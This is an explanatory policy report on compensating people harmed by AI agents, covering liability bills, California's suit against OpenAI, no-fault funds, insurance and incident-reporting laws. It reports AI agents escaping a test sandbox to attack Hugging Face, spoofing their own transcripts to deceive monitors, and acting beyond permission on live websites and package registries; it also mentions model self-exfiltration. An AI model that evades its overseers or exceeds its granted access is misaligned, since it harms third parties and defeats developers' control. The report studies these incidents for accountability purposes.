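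The bill would treat deployers more leniently, making them liable like developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, or if the developer cannot be held to account. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request, provided the developer is in court and able to pay. The billing firm's over-broad access key probably counts as neither modification nor intentional misuse. The clinic could perhaps still sue the firm under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

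Stanciuc reports two newer proposals. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It is aimed at incidents like the Hugging Face one and would probably not help the clinic, whose records disappeared through a valid access key. Representative Lori Trahan's draft is broader because it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes another Senate draft that combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims with limits on states' own AI rules.

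The White House also favours liability, but mainly as an alternative to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law works better than new regulation. That position is harder to defend for agents than for most products. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so without safety rules, victims lose one of the easiest ways to prove their case.

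The Future of Life Institute says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. A liability cap in the developer's contract with the billing firm does not bind the clinic, which never signed it. But after the billing firm pays the clinic, the cap can keep it from recovering much from the developer, so the cost stays with the firm that was easiest to sue. The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability under the Act or related state law.

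### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without waiting for any of these bills. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and relies on two older parts of state law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about how safely it tested its models. He also alleges that the company's practices endangered anyone whose computers were connected to the internet, and so created a public nuisance, which is broadly an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares.

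The complaint rejects the claim that "rogue" machines were to blame for the Hugging Face attack. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A negligence claim would likewise trace an act that no person chose back to decisions people made. It is for the court to decide whether the facts support this argument. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigation.

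The money at stake is hard to estimate. Smalley, in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and wants each defendant found responsible to pay $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists disgorgement, the surrender of profits from unlawful conduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted each of those as a violation, the penalty would be little more than $200,000 per defendant, but it would be far larger if the court counted each misled user.

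Victims may receive little of this money. Civil penalties go to public bodies, and restitution under the Unfair Competition Law generally returns what a defendant obtained from the victim. OpenAI did not receive what Hugging Face spent on investigating and repairing its systems, so restitution is a poor fit for those costs. The complaint's title does not mention damages, the usual remedy for such losses. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could still protect future victims and may be the most valuable part of the case.

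OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other labs is reasonable as a complaint about fairness, but it could hurt OpenAI in court because a danger that every major lab has identified is difficult to call unforeseeable.

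At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida's June 2026 suit includes claims of negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, and seeks damages. The suit concerns ChatGPT, not agents that break into other people's systems, but a ruling on those claims could affect what the clinic can argue.

### Cost, delay and claims too small to bring

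Critics say that liability would make useful technology more expensive or drive it away. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Some of this is probably right, since a company that pays for more harm will charge more or do less. But someone has to bear the clinic's $65,000 loss under any rule, and without liability the clinic bears it and so subsidises the agent. The criticism is stronger where companies would pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent, or would spend more on lawyers than victims received.

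Delay is a more serious problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that several years or even decades can pass between filing a tort claim and final judgment. Most viable claims settle first, so courts get few chances to decide how old rules apply to AI. The families in the *Vincennes* case waited eight years, even with a government pursuing their claim. Fear of a long case may encourage companies to be careful, but the clinic has to pay its staff while the case continues. An early payment of the kind discussed under amends could help, as long as the clinic kept its right to sue.

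Several legal tools partly address the problem of proof. A lawsuit can compel a company to disclose records, which a request for amends cannot do. Courts sometimes presume negligence from an accident when they have no evidence of how the defendant behaved, and the European directive and the AI LEAD Act contain similar aids for proving a defect. But the clinic has to know whom to sue before it can use any of these tools.

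Some harms are too small for any one victim to litigate. If each of the 300 patients lost $80 in wages, their combined loss would be $24,000, but none of them would sensibly hire a lawyer to recover $80. A class action lets many people sue together, and the AI LEAD Act would also allow successful claimants to recover reasonable legal fees. For harms in war, Crootof proposes an independent "International Representative Plaintiff" with the power to sue states on behalf of people who cannot. The nearest domestic equivalent is an attorney general, but one with a large caseload is unlikely to pursue a case about a single day of missed appointments at one clinic.

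### What the clinic and its patients could recover

The answers below assume that the clinic is a company and can identify the agent, and that the billing firm did not modify the developer's system. The AI LEAD Act column describes a bill, not current law.

| Who lost what | American negligence law | EU Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: $65,000 in recovery costs and lost income | Possibly all of it from the billing firm; a weaker claim against the developer | Nothing | Probably nothing, because the bill does not list companies among those who can sue |
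| Patients who lost a morning | Probably nothing | Nothing | Possibly lost wages from the developer, through a class action |
| Patient treated too late | Compensation from the billing firm for harm the delay caused | Compensation from the developer if its system was defective | Compensation from the developer for careless design or a defect |

The clinic's best claim is against the billing firm, which gave the agent more access than the job required. Even that claim is uncertain, because American courts generally refuse negligence claims by strangers for purely financial loss and have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If a court treats the records as property, the clinic can recover the $40,000 repair bill and probably the $25,000 of income lost because of the damage. Otherwise it may get nothing, however careless the firm was. To hold the developer liable,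 the clinic would have to show that reasonable care required something like a confirmation step before bulk deletion.

The billing firm could also argue that the clinic was partly at fault for having no backup. Many American states reduce an award by the victim's share of the fault, so if the clinic were found 20 percent responsible, a $65,000 award would fall to $52,000.

The patient who was treated too late suffered the kind of harm that best supports a claim, but that claim would be the hardest to prove. A doctor would have to separate the effect of the delay from that of the illness, and the billing firm would argue that it could not have foreseen an injury to someone it had never heard of. The patient may well sue the clinic first, since it is the only party the patient knows. The clinic could then pay for the agent's mistake twice, and would have to try to recover the second sum from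 the billing firm as well.

Winning a lawsuit doesn't guarantee payment. Suppose the billing firm owes the clinic $52,000, and its contract limits the developer's share to one year's fees, or $6,000. The firm must pay the other $46,000 itself. If it has only $20,000 in the bank, the clinic will collect $26,000 from the two companies, half of what the court awarded.

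## Paying from insurance or a common fund, whoever is at fault

A clinic that wins in court may wait a long time and still collect only part of its award. Under no-fault compensation, the clinic would send its invoices to an insurer or a fund, with evidence that an agent deleted its records. The insurer or fund would pay the $65,000 regardless of whether the billing firm or the developer had made the mistake, and even if the billing firm had no money. A fund could also pay when nobody can identify the agent's owner, as funds for victims of untraced drivers do in some countries.

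*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), written for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the case for no-fault compensation, the "net" of its title. The "stick" is liability, and the "carrot" is immunity from liability for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits. No-fault schemes avoid the cost and delay of proving fault, and can also cover harm that happens without serious carelessness. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs, although OpenAI had built safeguards to stop it buying things without permission. A lawsuit over whether those safeguards were reasonable would cost far more than the reporter lost. A fund would only have to check that the harm happened and falls into a category it covers.

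A no-fault scheme can also compensate victims who made small mistakes of their own. Haykel points out that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a person who is even one percent at fault for an injury generally recovers nothing. A clinic there that had failed to keep a backup could lose its whole negligence claim.

All of this assumes that cause is much easier to prove than fault. The American vaccine injury scheme suggests that this is sometimes true.

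### How the American vaccine scheme works

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 out of concern that lawsuits against manufacturers would lead to vaccine shortages. The money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella dose is taxed $2.25. The trust fund held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*).

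The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the procedure. An injured person files a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. Government reviewers examine the medical records, and a special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides the claim. The government publishes a table of the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they appear. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless someone proves another cause. Otherwise, the claimant has to supply a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

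Successful claimants can recover medical costs and lost earnings. The law caps payment for pain and suffering at $250,000, sets the payment for a death at the same amount, and allows no punitive damages. The program also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for many claims that fail, and lawyers may not charge their clients anything more. In return, injured people generally have to go through the program before suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000. They can reject an award and go to court, but if they accept it, they give up the right to sue over the same injury.

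The program had decided 26,670 claims by August 2026, paying 13,310 and dismissing 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that reviews the medical records. In the 2025 fiscal year it paid claimants $142.9 million in 1,037 awards, or about $138,000 each. It paid another $63.8 million for lawyers' fees and costs, 31 percent of the fund's total payments that year.

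Decisions take two to three years on average. Rizek says this is faster than other injury claims, but it is still slow for a scheme meant to pay people quickly. Congress allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 claims were waiting at the end of September 2025. Much evidently remains in dispute even when no one has to prove fault. HRSA says that about 60 percent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

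COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate federal program, which has paid far fewer people. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, fewer than 2 percent, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Only 90 claimants had received money. The two programs handle different products and kinds of claims, so the gap does not by itself show that one is less generous. But even a no-fault scheme can do little for people who cannot assemble the required proof. Some CICP claims failed because the claimants did not submit the required medical records.

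A scheme for agents would therefore need something like the vaccine table. For example, the scheme might presume that an agent caused the loss of records if its access key was used for a bulk deletion shortly before they disappeared. Unusual harms would still need individual proof.

### What a levy on agents might cost

As an invented example, suppose a country has one million AI agents and a fund pays 200 claims a year, averaging $65,000 each. The claims cost $13 million. Administration adds 15 percent, or $1.95 million, for a total of $14.95 million. Divided equally among the agents, the total is $14.95 per agent per year.

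The figure is low enough to make the idea attractive, but it depends on guesses. If claimants' lawyers took the same share as in the vaccine program, and the fund had no other overheads, the levy would be about $18.80. The number of claims is much less certain. Haykel calls the lack of data on agent failures a critical bottleneck, and notes that the limits of car accidents and vaccine injuries are fairly well understood, whereas agents can do harm in all sorts of settings. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as an agent, since a deployer can run a thousand copies for an hour and then delete them. It may be easier to charge developers by how much their customers use their models, which many developers already measure for billing.

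Joining would probably have to be compulsory. Haykel warns that the companies with the safest systems may leave a voluntary scheme to avoid subsidising riskier competitors. If companies withdrew the safest half of the million agents, which had caused only 40 of the 200 claims, the levy on each remaining agent would rise to $23.92 to cover the other 160. The companies with the safest remaining agents would then have a reason to leave too.

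A single $1 billion event would be a much bigger problem, equal to about 77 years of ordinary claims at $13 million a year. Ordinary claims are fairly predictable in total because a claim at one clinic does not make a claim at another more likely, but thousands of deployers may use the same model. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, warn that if only a few companies develop the leading models, one model's failure may harm many applications. They add that the worst AI disasters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and exceed what insurers can cover.

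The simplest way to protect the fund is to cap what it pays for any one event. With a cap of $100 million, victims of a $1 billion event would receive a tenth of their losses, and the clinic would get $6,500. The cap keeps the fund solvent but leaves the victims with most of the loss.

Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, would spread the loss more widely. If a $1 billion event had a one percent chance of happening each year, the average cost would be $10 million a year, or another $10 per agent. But a fund that saved the extra $10 each year would have only $30 million if the event came in the third year. A reinsurer can promise the full sum from the start because it holds capital against many unrelated risks. It would charge more than $10 per agent, and probably much more while the true probability is unknown.

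Nuclear power stations in the United States instead collect most of the money after an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If the damage exceeds that sum, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives a maximum of about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or roughly $15 billion in total. The NRC puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion and says the Act also caps operators' total liability. The Act made operators strictly liable, according to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). This is therefore liability insurance, but it works much like a no-fault scheme because victims do not have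 to prove carelessness.

Collecting contributions after an accident avoids tying up billions of dollars for one that may never happen. But nuclear operators pay their contributions in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), so a fund that wanted to pay victims at once might have to borrow. The method also depends on the contributors still being there to pay. Reactor operators are easy to find, but a small deployer facing a $1,000 charge for each of its agents could shut them down or close altogether. It would be easier to collect from large developers.

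Beyond some point, only a government can provide the money. It could lend the fund $1 billion and recover it through an extra $100 per agent for ten years, ignoring interest, or it could bear the loss itself. Tran reports the objection that public backing would make the public cover the losses while profits stay private, and notes that AI does not clearly provide a public good as vaccination does. This is a good reason to prefer a loan. The vaccine program protected manufacturers from lawsuits because the public needed their vaccines, and it is hard to see why the public should offer a similar bargain for agents that do work such as tidying billing accounts.

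### What insurers cover and exclude

Private insurance does not yet provide this protection. Most business liability policies pay an outsider only if the policyholder is legally liable, so the clinic would still need a good claim against the billing firm. Such a policy mainly ensures there is money to collect. Weil and colleagues suggest making insurance compulsory for some developers or deployers, as it is for drivers, which would at least guarantee victims a minimum amount.

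Until recently, ordinary policies often covered losses involving AI because they did not exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. Most current agents run on models that fit this description. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

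Many businesses may not have noticed these exclusions. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, cites Erin Kenneally, who says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in saying this, but Lucas and Jergler describe the same trend.

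Insurers that cover hacking and data loss are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE says its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for particular AI problems, such as false outputs or a model that performs badly.

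Most cyber policies, however, are written for security events such as break-ins. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. The clinic example fits this almost exactly, because the billing firm's agent deleted the records with a valid access key. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may also treat that as a non-cyber event. The clinic's own cyber policy, if it has one, might pay its recovery costs without a finding of fault, but the same wording could prevent this. Relying on such policies would also make potential victims pay premiums to cover damage by other people's agents.

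Exclusions may not last. Lyons compares them with the exclusions for hacking that insurers introduced about twenty years ago, after which a market for separate cyber policies developed. Claims Journal cites an estimate that this market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. A similar market may develop for agents, but firms are already using agents while insurers work out how to price the risk.

### Whether shared costs make companies careless

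The main objection to a common fund is moral hazard, meaning that companies will take less care if somebody else pays for their mistakes. In the earlier example of the billing firm's clean-up jobs, narrower access keys cost $20 a job and cut the expected damage from $65 to $6.50. If a fund paid for the damage and charged every agent the same levy, the narrower keys would still cost the firm $20 a job but save it nothing.

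The vaccine program shares this weakness, since the tax is the same whether or not a manufacturer is careful. But vaccine safety does not have to depend much on the tax, because regulators examine vaccines before anyone can sell them, while most agents go through no comparable review.

One answer is to charge safer companies less. An insurer could charge $5 for an agent that must ask a person before deleting records in bulk, and $25 for one that does not have to. If half of the million agents fell into each group, this would raise $15 million, about as much as the flat levy. Speakers on a panel at the research organisation RAND said insurers could also require documentation, testing and monitoring as conditions of cover (summarised in Saunders-Medina, 2025, *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*). But these prices encourage the right amount of care only if the $20 difference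 roughly matches the difference in risk. Insurers have few past claims to study, so they may end up charging less for good paperwork rather than for lower risk.

A fund could also pay the victim first and then recover the money from a careless company. Haykel gives the example of the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays when those responsible for a spill cannot or will not, and then pursues them for the cost. If an agent fund recovered $65,000 in 40 of its 200 annual cases, it would get back $2.6 million and could reduce the levy to $12.35, before legal costs. The fund and the company would still argue about fault, but the clinic would not have to wait for the outcome or pay for the dispute. A fund that handled hundreds of claims would also know much more than any one clinic about which products and practices repeatedly cause harm.

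Recovery is probably better for serious carelessness, because nobody has to predict risk. But the fund cannot recover from a company it can't identify, or from one with no money, and it would lose money pursuing small claims. An excess might work better for small claims. If the deployer had to pay the first $5,000 of any claim traced to its agent, even a firm whose carelessness nobody could prove would have some reason to limit what its access keys allow.

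The scheme could also leave the most serious cases to the courts. Haykel notes that no-fault car insurance in twelve American states preserves the right to sue over severe injuries. Haykel also suggests starting with small pilots, such as one for unauthorised transactions by financial agents, which would produce some of the data a broader scheme needs.

### The clinic's claim and its patients' claims

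No fund of this kind exists for agents, so this is a sketch of how one might work. The clinic would submit proof of its $65,000 loss and the hosting company's record showing that an agent's access key was used to delete the appointments. If its table covered bulk deletions, the fund would presume that the agent caused the loss and pay the full sum, perhaps within a few weeks. It could then look into why the billing firm's key allowed so much access and ask the firm to repay some or all of the money.

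If the hosting company had no such record, the claim would be much weaker. The fund could not pay for every empty diary, because disks fail, staff delete entries by mistake, and some clinics might blame an agent for their own errors. Under a no-fault scheme, a victim does not have to prove which company was careless, but must still show that an agent was involved.

Most of the 300 patients are in that position. They know only that they arrived for an appointment and the receptionist could not find it. They will not apply to a fund they have never heard of for a harm they blame on bad administration. So the fund would have to reach them through the clinic. It could pay the clinic on the condition that it notifies patients, which the clinic could do by using its restored records to send each of them a short explanation and a claim link.

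Reviewing 300 claims separately at $150 each would cost $45,000, almost twice the $24,000 in lost wages assumed earlier. It would be more sensible to pay a flat $80 to anyone on the restored list who confirmed that they had missed work. A $100 minimum claim, intended to keep out trivial cases, would exclude all of these patients. If including patients added $24,000 to each of the 200 annual claims, the average claim would rise to $89,000 and the levy to $20.47 per agent.

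The patient who was treated too late may not know there is anything to claim, because getting worse may have seemed like the natural course of the illness. Somebody at the clinic would have to check which missed appointments were urgent and tell the patient what had happened. The clinic might be more willing to do this if the patient could claim from the fund without accusing the clinic. The time limit for claims should also start when the patient learns the cause, since HRSA lists missed deadlines among the reasons for dismissing vaccine claims.

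No table could settle this patient's claim, so the patient would need the kind of medical proof that the vaccine program requires for injuries outside its table. If the fund copied that program's limits, it could pay in full for extra treatment and lost earnings but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. The decision might take years, so the fund should pay for urgent treatment in the meantime and let the patient reject the final award and sue.

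## Reporting incidents to an outside body that investigates

A no-fault fund can pay the clinic only if somebody connects the empty diary with an agent, and amends and lawsuits depend on the same discovery. The people best placed to make that connection usually work for a company that may have to pay, and that company often decides whether to tell anyone. Supporters of incident reporting would change this first, by creating a legal duty to send an incident report, which is a notice of a harmful or dangerous event, to a regulator or another outside body. They also want an investigator who does not answer to the company. Without these changes, people outside the company may never find out about the harm, so it may go uncompensated and other companies may not learn from it.

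The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack suggests that companies can learn from one another's disclosures. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had not noticed. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might not have looked. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped at companies that kept quiet.

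Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies disclose cyberattacks by their agents. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of a television interview, he also asks for "agent traces", which would show what engineers asked an agent to do and what steps it took. Outsiders could then tell a human mistake from a fault in the system or the model. The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* compares the disclosure rule he wants with laws that make companies report leaks of personal data, which put the duty on the company that was broken into. Delangue says Hugging Face had to report the attack on it to the authorities and the public, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI had to report it to anyone in the United States.

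METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, called for independent investigations in July 2026. It had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would log incidents and submit the worst to an investigation that independent researchers lead or at least review. The researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would try to determine whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

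The clinic mostly needs the narrower inquiry, to learn whose agent deleted the records, when, and with what access. A court or fund could pay the clinic before anyone understood why the model behaved as it did. METR's deeper questions matter more for clinics that could be harmed later, because the answers help the developer judge whether its fix will work.

Representative Greg Casar demanded mandatory disclosure of security incidents soon after the attack became public (Fortune, 2026). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting backed by investigation.

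### Who controls the investigation

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited what they could examine. According to Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. The article argues for a regulator that can investigate and compel companies to hand over evidence.

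A company can also control what an outside reviewer publishes. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions and that Anthropic redacted nothing. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto also affects which reviews the public sees. A company with the same right after an incident could suppress a finding that a victim needed. METR expects different terms in future.

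Under the military procedure, commands assess their own operations, so it is a weak model for outside investigation. LawAI's recommendations for California would let the state's emergency office compel records and testimony, require a developer to investigate specified questions, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

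### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 was the first US state law to require developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models, to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use an identical definition of a reportable incident, and both take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the same group as frontier models.

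| Law | Who reports | Which events | How fast | To whom | Duty to tell the person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days of discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same definition as California | Within 72 hours | State authorities | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Same definition as California | Arnold and Llerena's comparison gives no deadline | State authorities | None |
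| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office | None |

All of these duties fall on developers, so the billing firm would not have to report anything. A California report also contains very little. According to LawAI's recommendations on SB 53, a developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The emergency office can share reports with other parts of the state and federal government, but it gives the public only aggregated information once a year, so victims might not recognise their own cases in it.

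### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against the definition the three states share, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if it causes death or bodily injury
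- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a frontier model against its own developer, under further conditions

The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it qualifies only if the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether it had, because the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception is now stronger, because LawAI reports that some agents successfully spoofed their own transcripts, which looks a lot like deceiving the people monitoring them.

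The deception must also have happened "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation, and KQED reads the law as expressly excluding it. Arnold and Llerena disagree because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since "this behavior" most naturally refers to the deception.

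The hardest condition is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions, and that an attack with limited financial harm is far from mass injury. One could reply that agents able to escape their developer's controls and break into another company are exactly what a catastrophe would require. But a developer that preferred not to report could still defend its choice.

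SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI says public data do not confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack meets this threshold.

The definition is also circular. A report is supposed to give the state the facts it needs to judge how dangerous an incident was, but the developer must make that judgment before it has to report. LawAI would instead list events that a developer can observe, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, and make them reportable whether or not harm resulted. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. Developers would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without such procedures, a company could avoid a deadline that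 starts at discovery by not looking for incidents.

These changes might happen. California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face one.

### How the EU rules differ

OpenAI did report the attack to the European AI Office, but the AI Act's text may not have required it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

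- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only harm to property plausibly fits the definition, and LawAI says that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems with a particular purpose, then added the rules on general-purpose models without adapting the definition.

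The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, similarly covers breaches that a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to. The guidelines mention "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible given the purpose of the rules, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

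The model usually has to be on the EU market too. The main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July 2026, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. An attack by internal models alone might not have to be reported.

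So the European rules cover more than the state laws, mostly because the Commission interprets them broadly. They also leave companies considerable discretion. LawAI says OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### Proposals in Washington

Congress has not passed a law on reporting AI incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the Trump administration's framework for advanced models, presented to companies in August, had no process for public reports of incidents that happen before a model's release. But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any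 harm. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website.

The demand for a remedy is unusual among reporting proposals. But in mid-October the task force was still designing its process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for companies to follow when handling incidents.

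Several bills would create firmer rules. Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed one in June that would give companies seven days to report breaches to the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, would set national standards for incident reporting and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A single standard would be simpler, but whether it helped victims would depend on what the bill counted as an incident.

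The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, is mainly about stopping dangerous models. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow a model, and to report incidents. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A shutdown could protect people from a model that was still attacking, but it would not repair the systems it had already damaged. When CBS asked Delangue whether he wanted the bill, he didn't endorse it and argued for transparency and wider access to models instead.

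The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is closer to the clinic's problem because it deals with the organisations that deploy agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write standards for using agents securely. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do and a continuous inventory of every agent an organisation runs. Gottheimer wants companies to know "exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. The bill would push federal contractors to meet the standards, but they would be voluntary for most organisations, including the billing firm unless it wanted government work.

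A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### Should reporting protect a company from liability?

An incident report, like a letter of acknowledgement, can be used as evidence against the company that sends it. A duty to report is also hard to enforce when only the company knows what happened. One solution is to reduce the legal risk of reporting, and the usual model for this is air accident investigation.

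The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents in the United States separately from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry. The Board's job is to find the cause and prevent another accident, not to decide who should pay. American law keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so people can cooperate with less fear that its conclusions will decide a case against them. Families can still sue the airline or the manufacturer, and can use maintenance records, their own experts and the investigators' factual findings. The Board also briefs families on what it is learning, and none of the AI reporting laws requires anyone to do this.

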